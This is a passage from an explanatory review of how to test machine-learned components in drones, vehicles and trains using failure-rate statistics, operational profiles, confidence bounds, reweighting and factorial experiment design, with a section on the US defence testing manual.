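# Testing AI in physical and security-critical systems with designed experiments and statistics

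## Learned systems in physical settings and the statistics needed to test them

Testing a machine-learned system in a physical setting means running it a limited number of times and inferring how it will behave, and how often it will fail, in the many more situations it will meet in use. These systems drive cars, move robots, guide aircraft and guard industrial networks. Each is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses and acts on the physical world. Each has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from explicit written rules. A drone that lands using a camera is a small example with most of the difficulties of the larger systems.

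### A drone that lands by camera

Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, built such a drone in a simulator. A neural network trained on aerial photographs of helipads takes a camera image and outputs a bounding box, a rectangle around the helipad in the image. Ordinary software then compares this box with a target area in the camera's field of view. The sideways distance between the two gives the horizontal error, and the difference in their sizes gives the vertical error, because the pad fills more of the image as the drone descends. A controller multiplies the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change each by a fixed gain, and combines the results into a velocity command. The drone moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats until the drone lands.

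The helipad detector is the only learned component in this loop. Its output helps determine the next image it receives, so its score on a fixed set of photographs is a poor guide to how well the drone lands. The controller may correct for a misplaced bounding box within a second, or the error may send the drone to a position where the next image is even harder to interpret.

Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, reported failures that a test of the detector alone would not have exposed. The detector in their best drone missed 2 percent of landing markers, yet 16 percent of its simulated landings failed. When they moved the landing software to the small computer that the drone would carry, 28 percent failed, largely because the slower machine sometimes produced a new path too late to avoid an obstacle. Outdoors, drift in the satellite positioning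 put false obstacles into the drone's map, which occasionally left the path planner with no valid route.

### Why the usual software tests fall short

Developers of ordinary safety-critical software start from written requirements. For airborne software, the DO-178 standard requires developers to keep a traceable record of development and demonstrate that the system performs its intended function, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for a helipad detector, since it would have to state which patterns among several hundred thousand pixels count as a helipad. Training examples take the place of the specification, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They are always an incomplete specification because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

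Repairing a neural network also differs from repairing ordinary code. A programmer who finds a failure in ordinary code can usually trace it to particular lines, change them and run the test again. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters, and the National Academies committee judged it impossible to find errors or gaps by inspecting them. Developers usually retrain the network on more examples instead. Retraining changes many parameters together, so the new version can fail cases that the old version passed.

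Learned systems can also be sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In one well-known demonstration, an alteration too slight for a person to notice caused an image classifier to label a school bus as an ostrich. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains what this sensitivity means for testing. The performance of an aircraft or a gun generally changes smoothly between tested conditions, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as speeds near that of sound. For many learned components, no theory predicts where sharp changes will occur, and failures may be scattered among conditions that look harmless. Two successful landings, from starting heights of 50 and 60 metres, are therefore weaker evidence about a landing from 55 metres than they would be for a conventional autopilot.

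For these reasons the National Academies committee concluded that verification has to rely on testing. It also contrasted the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The gap is real, but the two figures measure different things. The ImageNet figure is an error rate per image, while the requirement for flight control limits failures per hour of operation. A control loop that processes many images a second can tolerate some mistakes but not others.

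A trained detector with fixed parameters will normally return the same box for the same image every time. It can still have a failure rate, because the light, the wind and the landing pad vary from flight to flight in combinations nobody can predict. Some safety engineers nevertheless reject the idea of a failure rate for software altogether. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware techniques deal with random failures, while software fails systematically, from a flaw in its design, so measuring random failures is infeasible and does not help to uncover the flaw. The paper is largely right that software fails systematically, but this does not rule out a failure rate when the operating conditions vary randomly. Its other objection holds, since a failure rate does not tell an engineer what to repair.

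### From conditions of use to a failure rate

To state a failure rate, testers must first define a trial, define a failure, and describe the conditions in which the system will work. A trial is one run of the system under stated conditions that ends in a recorded outcome, here one attempted landing. A failure is an outcome that does not meet a criterion set before the trial. Rasul and Yoon counted a landing as a success if the drone came within 4 metres of the pad's centre horizontally and within 3 metres of the ideal height, and as a failure otherwise.

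The first part of that description is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the drone, this might be any dry weather with wind below a stated speed, by day or night. The second part is the operational profile, which adds how often each condition occurs in use. Two operators can share a design domain but have very different profiles if one delivers parcels at midday and the other flies medical samples after dark.

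The failure rate is the probability of failure averaged over the profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write it for automated vehicles as a weighted sum. If the domain divides into $n$ conditions, $w_i$ is the share of use that falls in condition $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in that condition, then

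$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i .$$

Suppose that a parcel drone has the following figures, invented for illustration.

| Condition | Share of landings | Probability of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Dusk | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Night | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.035 |

The failure rate is 3.5 percent, and more than half of the failures occur at night, when only a tenth of landings take place. For an operator who makes 40 percent of landings by day, 10 percent at dusk and 50 percent at night, the same drone would have a failure rate of 10.8 percent. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a profile.

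Zhao and colleagues also give a finer version of the formula, which answers the point about systematic failure. Let $x$ describe a situation completely, down to the gust and the shadow. The system then either fails in it or does not, so write $I(x)=1$ for failure and $I(x)=0$ otherwise. With $p(x)$ as the operational profile,

$$\theta = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

All the probability now comes from $p(x)$. The 20 percent for night in the table means that the drone fails in a fifth of night situations, weighted by how often they arise.

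In practice, testers know the profile only roughly, and it changes over time. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as examples. The profile will also omit some conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that models in service are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data, and a profile based on the same records will probably omit those conditions too.

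### Counting failures

A tester who draws landings at random from the profile does not observe $\theta$. The tester observes a count. If each of $n$ trials fails with probability $\theta$, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the number of failures $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

The parcel drone with $\theta = 0.035$ fails about once in every 29 landings. The probability that it completes ten landings without a failure is $0.965^{10}$, or about 70 percent. The probability of one failure is about 25 percent, and of two or more about 5 percent. A ten-landing test of this drone will therefore most likely show no failures.

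A car on a long journey does not divide so naturally into trials, and testers count failures per mile or per hour instead. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the count over $m$ miles follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(K=k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda m}(\lambda m)^k}{k!}.$$

A car that averages two failures per 100,000 miles is expected to fail once in a 50,000-mile test. The probability of no failures is $e^{-1}$, or about 37 percent, and the probability of three or more is about 8 percent. Two identical cars could therefore finish the test with zero and three failures.

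Both models assume that the failure rate stays constant and that trials or miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions, though the models often remain useful approximations. Ten landings on one sunny afternoon are not independent, because if low sun blinds the camera once, it will probably do so again ten minutes later, so they provide less information than ten landings spread over a year.

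### Bounds and errors

An estimated failure rate needs a statement of how far off it may be, because the number of failures varies by chance. A confidence bound is a limit computed by a method that correctly bounds the true value in at least a stated share of repeated tests. If a drone makes ten landings without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate $\theta$ is the value at which that result would have had only a 5 percent chance. Solving $(1-\theta)^{10}=0.05$ gives $\theta = 0.26$, so the test is compatible with a drone that fails one landing in four. The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests, not the probability that this particular drone's rate is below 0.26. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior judgement about the rate and produce a credible interval. Rasul and Yoon used a Bayesian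 method for their landing probabilities.

*FalconWing* (2025) reports tests of a light fixed-wing aircraft that lands using a camera. All ten simulated landings succeeded, as did eight of ten real ones. The upper bounds on the failure rates are 26 and 51 percent, respectively. If the true failure rate were 10 percent in both settings, ten landings would produce no failures about 35 percent of the time and two or more about 26 percent of the time, so the counts from these small tests do not by themselves establish that the real aircraft does worse than the simulated one. The conditions of the two failures are better evidence of a difference, since both followed a steep nose-down start, with flicker in the video signal.

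Testers often have to make a decision as well as estimate a number. Suppose a drone fails 20 percent of its landings and an engineer proposes a new detector. The tester could wrongly conclude that the detector reduces failures, or could miss a real reduction. The significance level is the largest accepted probability of the first error, commonly 5 percent. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size.

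Suppose testers make 30 landings and declare an improvement if at most two fail. A detector with the old failure rate of 20 percent would pass with probability 4.4 percent, which is within the 5 percent significance level. If the new detector has cut the failure rate to 5 percent, the test has an 81 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the rate has only halved, to 10 percent, this chance, called the test's power, is 41 percent, so the test is more likely to miss the improvement than to detect it. A result of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the test was too small. Ten landings could not demonstrate an improvement at the 5 percent level even if all of them succeeded, because an unimproved drone has an 11 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The number of trials needed must be calculated for each claim.

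### Three questions, three choices of trials

A tester can use 60 landings of the parcel drone to study which conditions change its performance, where it fails, or how often it will fail in use.

To learn which conditions matter, the tester varies them deliberately. A condition the tester controls, such as lighting, is called a factor, and its settings, such as day, dusk and night, are its levels. The response is whatever the tester measures in each trial, such as distance from the pad's centre. A sensible plan is 20 landings at each level. Drawing the 60 landings from the operational profile instead would give about six at night, and a drone that fails a fifth of its night landings has a 26 percent chance of passing all six. With several factors, the tester also has to use a factorial design to plan for combinations of their levels.

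To find where the drone fails, the tester has to search for bad conditions. The tester tries low sun, sees the drone land off centre, adds a wet pad that reflects the glare, and continues from the worst result. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends separate methods for average and worst-case performance because a designed experiment can describe the average, but the worst cases may lie between its planned points. Suppose that 25 of the 60 landings fail. That 42 percent depends on how well the tester searched, and a better search would have produced a higher figure for the same drone. Repairing a long list of failures also does not necessarily make the drone much safer, because some faults rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation.

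The drone's failure rate in use depends on the profile of landing conditions, so the direct way to estimate it is to draw trials at random from that profile. This would give about 42 landings by day, 12 at dusk and 6 at night, with roughly two failures expected. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) likewise separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

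Trials chosen for one purpose can sometimes serve another if the tester knows how the mix of trials differs from the profile. The plan with twenty landings at each level would produce an average of five failures in 60 landings, or 8.3 percent, which is more than twice the true rate. Weighting the result at each level by that level's share of use, $0.70\times0.01+0.20\times0.04+0.10\times0.20$, gives an expected rate of 3.5 percent, which matches the true rate. The 25 failures from the search cannot be corrected this way unless the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each situation and how often that situation arises in use.

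## Defining a trial, a failure and the conditions to sample from

Before the first run, testers have to decide where a trial starts and ends, which outcomes count as failures, who or what judges the outcome, and which conditions the trials represent. Two competent teams can test the same parcel drone and report different failure rates if they make these decisions differently.

### Trials, failure criteria and judges

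Suppose the drone makes 100 landing attempts. It lands on the pad in 90, misses the pad in 4, and abandons the landing and climbs away in 6. The failure rate is 4 percent if an abandoned landing counts as a safe outcome and 10 percent if it counts as a failure. If the testers discard the abandoned attempts, the rate is 4 out of 94, or 4.3 percent. Testers could use either of the lower figures to study crashes, but would need the 10 percent figure to study late parcels. They need to write down the counting rule before the test, because choosing it after seeing the results would let them choose the failure rate. They also need to decide beforehand how to count runs in which a safety pilot takes over or faulty test equipment spoils the result.

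The length of a trial also matters. A landing test that starts 20 metres above the pad cannot reveal a position error that builds up over a ten-minute flight. A test that starts in mid-air also needs a realistic spread of starting positions and speeds, because the earlier part of a real flight would have determined them.

The failure criterion has to be something a person or an instrument can check. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists subjective, untestable and poorly defined requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. Replacing a requirement such as "lands gently" with "touches down at less than one metre per second" gives a criterion that two judges with the same recording will apply in the same way.

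A simulator records the exact position of every object, so a short program can judge each simulated landing. Outdoors, testers need a measurement that does not come from the system under test. If the drone's position estimate has drifted by three metres, a judge who relies on it will record a landing three metres off the pad as good. For some learned components, testers have no independent answer to compare the output with, which software testers call the oracle problem. One response is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the result, such as brightening an image slightly, and checks that the output stays the same. This check cannot catch an error that occurs in both outputs, such as failing to detect the pad in either image.

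Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes change the measured rate. Let $s$ be the share of true failures that the judge records as failures, and $f$ the share of successes that the judge wrongly records as failures. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the recorded rate is

$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose a reviewer watching videos of the parcel drone catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good landings. If the true failure rate is 3.5 percent, the recorded rate is $0.9\times0.035+0.02\times0.965$, or 5.1 percent, and more than a third of the recorded failures are false. For a drone that fails once in 1,000 landings, the same reviewer would record a rate of 2.1 percent, about 21 times the true rate. Testers can recover the true rate $\theta$ from the recorded rate $q$ with $\theta=(q-f)/(s-f)$ if they know the shares of failures caught, $s$, and of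 good landings wrongly flagged, $f$. To estimate $s$ and $f$, they have to re-examine a random sample of trials more carefully, including trials that the reviewer passed.

### From component errors to system failures

A developer often has an accuracy figure for the learned component long before anyone has tested the whole system. Estimating the system's failure rate from that figure requires knowing how the errors are spread over time. Suppose that a helipad detector misses the pad in 2 percent of images, that each landing involves 100 images, and that the drone fails if the detector misses five images in a row. If the misses are independent, five in a row will occur in about one landing in three million. If the detector still misses 2 percent of images but the misses come in bursts of ten, because low sun briefly blinds the camera, there is one burst for every five landings on average.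 About 18 percent of landings then contain at least one burst and fail.

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models how errors pass between the stages of a self-driving car's perception system. One component finds objects in camera images, and another finds them in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A third, the locator, combines their results to place each object on the road. An error is primary if it arises within a component that received good input, and propagated if bad input from an earlier component caused it. The record of an error doesn't show which kind it is. An early error makes a later one more likely but not certain, because the other detector may compensate.

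Pan and colleagues therefore gave the locator an error rate that jumps after each upstream error and then decays. If upstream errors occurred at times $t_j$, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_0+\sum_{t_j<t}\alpha\beta e^{-\beta (t-t_j)}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the rate of primary errors, $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect of an upstream error fades, and $\alpha$ is the average number of extra errors that one upstream error causes. In the paper's numerical example, each of the two detectors makes 0.2 errors per unit of time, $\lambda_0$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The locator's average error rate is then $0.5+2\times0.2\times0.3=0.62$, and 19 percent of its errors come from the detectors. A developer who tested the locator alone, on perfect input, would measure a rate of 0.5 and miss the errors that the detectors cause.

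They also ran a driving simulator in which a program corrupted the detectors' output at set rates, chosen to imitate published results for bad weather. In snow, for example, the program injected errors with probability 0.40 for the camera detector and 0.25 for the lidar detector. Each drive lasted 200 seconds, and they repeated each of seven weather scenarios 30 times. They fitted their model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The model did about as well as standard reliability models that ignore upstream errors when the weather was steady, and much better when bad weather came and went.

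The comparison somewhat favoured their model, because the standard models had no information about the weather and had to forecast a spell of bad weather from a mostly clear record. The experiment is good evidence that an average error rate predicts poorly when conditions change. To show how much tracking propagation contributes, the team would also have needed a rival model that took the weather into account.

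### One classifier with three accuracies

The remaining decision is which population of conditions to sample from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates it with a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. The program correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90 percent accuracy, and the customer hires two testers, who each collect 1,000 photographs.

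| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would report that the program easily meets the promised standard, and the second that it falls short. Neither misjudged a photograph. A larger test would not settle the disagreement, because the testers would still report 94 and 86 percent with a million photographs if each kept the same proportions of cats and dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the program just passes.

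### A probability model of railway conditions

A single ratio can describe a population of dogs and cats, but a description of the conditions a driverless train meets has to cover weather, track, signals, crossings and traffic. Wiesbrock's method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the train's surroundings, their properties and the values each property can take. Choosing one value for every property gives an abstract test case, such as a freight line with three gentle curves, light rain and a car on a crossing. The method then assigns a probability to each abstract test case, and Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

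There are too many combinations to specify these probabilities one at a time. Instead, the modeller specifies how often each value occurs overall, using figures that weather services and railway institutes can often supply, and describes how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

The dependencies keep unrealistic combinations of conditions out of the test cases. Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of days are cold, 70 percent are warm, and it snows on 5 percent of days. If the algorithm treated temperature and snow as independent, 3.5 percent of the test cases would have snow on a warm day. If the modeller adds the rule that snow falls only in the cold, the only probabilities that satisfy it and preserve the overall frequencies are 5 percent cold with snow, 25 percent cold without snow and 70 percent warm without snow.

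Many dependencies are looser than that. Temperature tends to follow the time of day along a curve $F(t)$ that peaks around midday, but it does not follow it exactly. The algorithm looks for the joint distribution $p(T,t)$ of temperature and time that stays as close to the curve as the known frequencies allow:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{t,T}\,|T-F(t)|\;p(T,t),\qquad \sum_T p(T,t)=p_{\text{time}}(t),\quad \sum_t p(T,t)=p_{\text{temp}}(T).$$

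This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software solves. The solution usually follows the curve too closely, so the modeller can add noise that spreads some of the probability to neighbouring values. The algorithm then rescales the table until the overall frequencies are correct again.

For the railway, the model first samples a type of line. In Wiesbrock's example, 10 percent of lines are urban and 40 percent carry freight. It then samples between three and seven sections of track, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and makes long, gentle curves more likely on fast lines. It samples weather, signals, stations, woods, crossing roads and cars in the same way. A last step turns each category into a number. For example, a "fast" vehicle, defined as travelling at 50 to 150 kilometres per hour, might get a speed of 87. A simulator can then render the scene and present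 it to the train's obstacle detector, and a series of checks marks the trial as passed or failed.

Some requirements concern only part of the population. People rarely appear on railway tracks, so a sample of ordinary scenes would contain very few of them. To test whether a detector finds people, the tester samples only from scenes with a person, keeping their relative proportions. Wiesbrock uses the same step for fairness. If the two groups were equally common, a detector that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million would miss about one person in 100 million overall. It could meet an overall limit of one in 100 million while missing dark-skinned people at twice that rate, so the tester has to sample each group separately and apply the limit to each.

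A research project on driverless trains has used an early, rudimentary version of the model to generate test scenes for an obstacle detector. Wiesbrock gives no failure rate for a real detector and leaves a full trial and a comparison with conventional methods to later work. The method is a well-specified way to build a test population, but there is little evidence yet about how accurate the resulting failure rates are.

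### When the model of conditions is wrong

If the model gives condition $i$ a share $v_i$ and its true share is $w_i$, the estimated failure rate will be off by

$$\sum_i (v_i-w_i)\,\theta_i .$$

A wrong share therefore matters only to the extent that failure rates differ between conditions. The parcel drone, for example, fails 1 percent of its landings by day, 4 percent at dusk and 20 percent at night. If the model wrongly shifts five percentage points of use from night to day, the estimated failure rate falls from 3.5 to 2.55 percent. The same shift from dusk to day lowers it only to 3.35 percent. More trials drawn from the same model reduce the random error but not the error from wrong shares.

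A model can also get the frequency of each condition right but be wrong about how often conditions occur together. Suppose 10 percent of a drone's landings are at night and 20 percent are on a wet pad, and the drone fails only on wet pads at night, in 40 percent of such landings. If the model treats night and wetness as independent, 2 percent of its landings combine the two, and the estimated failure rate is 0.8 percent. But if dew wets the pad for half of the night landings, the true share is 5 percent and the true failure rate is 2 percent. Wiesbrock's railway example also leaves out a dependence, since its cars do not slow down as they approach the crossing.

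Omitted conditions are the hardest to deal with. If the model leaves out a share $\varepsilon$ of actual use, the true failure rate could be higher than the estimate by nearly $\varepsilon$. If it leaves out 1 percent of the parcel drone's use, the true rate could be about 4.5 percent instead of the estimated 3.5, which an operator might tolerate. For a train that must fail less than once in a million trials, leaving out a tenth of a percent could mean that the true rate is a thousand times the limit.

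Wiesbrock argues that a rough model is still better than none. He cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which rough models gave much better estimates than test sets that cover combinations evenly. Testers can check the model's frequencies and correlations against field records, and show sampled scenes to railway operators, who may notice what is missing. They can also recompute the failure rate under several plausible profiles. If the system passes under all of them, the uncertainty about the profile does not affect the decision.

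### Reweighting existing results

Many projects already have results from a test set that wasn't drawn from a profile. The tester can label each old trial with its condition and give it the weight $w_i/v_i$, where $w_i$ is the condition's share in use and $v_i$ is its share in the old test set. For the first tester's photographs, each dog gets a weight of $0.429/0.1=4.29$ and each cat $0.571/0.9=0.63$. The program got 15 dogs and 45 cats wrong. After weighting, these count as about 93 errors in 1,000, which gives the correct accuracy of 90.7 percent. Weighting the second tester's photographs in the same way gives the same figure.

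Reweighting removes the bias but makes the result less precise. The first tester's result depends heavily on 100 dogs, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 1.6 percentage points. It would have been 0.9 points if the 1,000 photographs had been in the German proportions. After reweighting, the first tester's 1,000 photographs provide about as much information as 325 in those proportions.

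The method also requires old trials in every condition that matters, because no weight can make up for a condition with no results. The old trials must also be typical of their condition. If the first tester's dogs were all studio portraits, the weights would correct for the number of dogs but not for the lighting. Wiesbrock proposes dividing conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each one, though he concedes that testers can hardly ever do this systematically. Each division also leaves fewer trials per condition, which makes the estimate less precise.

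### Trials that depend on one another

A team that tests a drone at an airfield for ten days, with 20 landings a day, has 200 results, but landings on the same day are not independent. Survey statisticians measure how much information this costs by the design effect,

$$D = 1+(m-1)\,r ,$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $r$ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. The variance of the estimated failure rate is $D$ times what it would be with independent trials, so $n$ trials are worth about $n/D$ independent ones.

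With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1+19\times0.1=2.9$, so the 200 landings give about as much information as 69 independent ones. If none of the 200 failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 4.2 percent. A tester who treated the landings as independent would report 1.5 percent.

Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between days. It would arise if the drone failed 0.5 percent of its landings on half of the days and 19.5 percent on the other half. Testers can estimate $r$ by comparing the variation in results between days with the variation within days, although ten days give only a rough estimate.

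The formula also shows that spreading landings over more days raises the effective number more than adding landings to each day. Doubling the landings to 40 a day over the same ten days raises it only from 69 to 82, and no number of landings on those ten days could raise it above 100, which is the number of days divided by $r$. Spreading the original 200 landings over 20 days, at 10 a day, raises it to 105.

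Readings from the same simulated drive also form a group. Each drive by Pan and colleagues lasted 200 seconds and produced 20 readings a second, or 4,000 in total. If every pair of readings from a drive had a correlation of 0.1, the whole drive would provide only as much information as about ten independent readings. In practice the correlation weakens as readings get further apart in time, so the loss would be smaller, but a count of images or readings nearly always overstates the size of a test. In the extreme case, a simulator repeats a run with the same random numbers and gets the same outcome every time, so a thousand repetitions count as one trial.

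### The US defence manual

The US military has turned several of these decisions into policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, covers operational testing of systems with learned components. Operational testing checks whether a system works in realistic conditions with its intended users. The manual separates four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Use | Do developers have it? |
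|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking learning and tuning settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in operational conditions | No |

The independent set must not contain any example from the other three sets, and the testers must withhold it from the developers. Otherwise the developers could tune the model to the test, deliberately or not, and its score would overstate how well it handles new cases. The set is also supposed to grow over time. New examples help keep it independent, because developers who retrain after each round of results gradually learn what it contains.

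The independent set must represent operational conditions and also include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data, to show how the system copes with change. These two purposes call for different samples, so if testers deliberately make a third of the set unusual, they have to label those examples and either report their results separately or reweight them.

The manual leaves test agencies to define when a test is adequate and gives two example criteria, neither with a threshold. The first is the diversity of the test set, measured by how similar it is to the training set. The second is whether combinations of features that occur in operations, such as a wet pad at night, also appear in the data. This is close to combinatorial coverage, the share of all combinations of a few factor levels that appear in a test set. The second criterion also includes how closely the test set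 matches the operational environment, and measuring that requires a model of frequencies like Wiesbrock's.

The Department of Defense manual requires testing the learned component as part of the complete system, including any effects of compressing the model to fit its hardware. Testing the component by itself is optional. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover a drone whose controller learned to fly through reinforcement learning in a simulator.

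The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still showed the manual as in force and unamended. The list includes changes to other manuals up to July 10, 2026. The manual's practical force is less certain because a January 2026 strategy, described in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Much of the manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive those parts. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Those are generative models, which the manual does not cover.

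The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, has shrunk. A Department of Defense memorandum of May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), ordered it to cut its civilian posts to 30 and stop all work that the law does not require. The figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the number before the cut as 126.

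The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, often in areas outside their background. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the office also put its annual reports, which had been public for years, behind a login that requires a department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of US military weaknesses from the reports.

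## Factorial experiments: measuring how conditions change performance

A profile records how often the drone will meet each condition, but the tester must still find out which conditions affect its landings. A factorial experiment does this by varying several conditions at once, in a pattern that lets the tester separate their effects. The method belongs to design of experiments, a branch of statistics that grew out of crop trials in the 1920s.

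### Factors, levels and response

Planning starts with a list of every condition that might affect a landing, which is longer than the budget allows. Slides that the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) uses to train its staff, included in its *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), give three options for each condition: vary it deliberately, hold it constant, or let it vary and record its value. The choice depends on how strongly the condition is likely to affect the result, how often it changes in use, and how much it costs to control.

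Recording a condition rather than setting it takes little effort, but some of its levels may never occur. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), the office's director objected to a Navy plan for testing the defences of an assault ship. The testers meant only to record the direction each target came from, although the ship's guns were not arranged symmetrically. They were steering the targets by remote control and could have set the direction.

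Suppose the team testing the landing drone settles on five factors with two levels each.

| Factor | Easier level (−1) | Harder level (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Night |
| Wind | Calm | Gusty |
| Surface | Dry pad | Wet pad |
| Camera blur | Sharp | Blurred |
| Approach angle | Shallow | Steep |

Each level needs a measurable definition, such as gusts of 8 metres per second. Levels that are far apart make an effect easier to detect, but a level can be too hard. If the drone fails every landing at night, the team can't learn from the night landings how wind or blur affects performance. A few trial runs at the harder levels will expose this problem before the full experiment. The response is whether each landing succeeds, and the team also measures the drone's distance from the pad's centre.

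### Changing one factor at a time

The obvious plan is to start from the easiest setting and change one factor at a time, which requires six settings. This plan misses interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. DOT&E's slides include a worked example with 16 shots of an air-to-ground missile, which combine two ranges, two altitudes, two airspeeds and two versions of the missile. Averaging the miss distances in groups of four shots gives this pattern:

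| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

Increasing range and airspeed together more than triples the miss distance, although increasing either one alone from short range and lower airspeed reduces it slightly. A tester who changed only one factor at a time from that starting point would naturally conclude that neither does any harm.

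Even researchers who advocate designed experiments can fall back on varying one factor at a time. Van der Meer, Steinbrink and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Experiments aided Holistic Testing of Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, set out a procedure for testing power grids with designed experiments. Their example was a simulated 120 megavolt-ampere wind plant, with no learned component, that had to stay connected during a grid fault. In a preliminary screening, they changed three control settings one at a time and judged the resulting curves by eye. One setting was the gain that determines how much reactive current the plant injects to support the voltage. Gains of 1.0 or more clearly damped the swings in a nearby generator's speed. They then compared two rules for limiting the plant's current and fixed the better one for all later work. They made this comparison only at a gain of 1.0, so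 they could not tell from the screening whether the better rule depends on the gain.

One-at-a-time plans also waste runs. If the drone team has 160 landings and six settings, each setting gets about 27, so the team estimates each factor's effect by comparing about 27 landings with 27 others. In a factorial plan, the team splits the 160 landings equally between day and night, and also equally by wind, surface, blur and angle. Every landing contributes to all five comparisons, so each one compares 80 landings with the other 80.

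The gain in power is large. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, $n$ landings at each level and a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level,

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{|p_2-p_1|-1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}{\sqrt{\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a factor raises the failure rate from 10 to 25 percent. With 80 landings at each level the fraction is $(0.150-0.118)/0.059=0.55$, and the power is 0.71. With 27 it is $(0.150-0.203)/0.101=-0.52$, and the power is 0.30. Giving the baseline more landings, since every comparison uses it, raises this to 0.4 at best. To match the factorial plan, the one-at-a-time tester would need 80 landings at each of six settings, or 480 in all.

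### Thirty-two settings or sixteen

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of factor levels, which means $2^5=32$ combinations for five factors with two levels each. It can estimate 31 separate effects: five for individual factors, ten for interactions between two factors, and 16 for interactions among three or more. Testers usually expect most of the interactions among three or more factors to be small, so they can use a half fraction, which tests only 16 of the 32 combinations.

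One good half keeps the settings in which an odd number of factors are at their harder level. In terms of the codes −1 and +1, the product of the five levels is then always +1:

$$x_{\text{light}}\,x_{\text{wind}}\,x_{\text{surface}}\,x_{\text{blur}}\,x_{\text{angle}}=1 .$$

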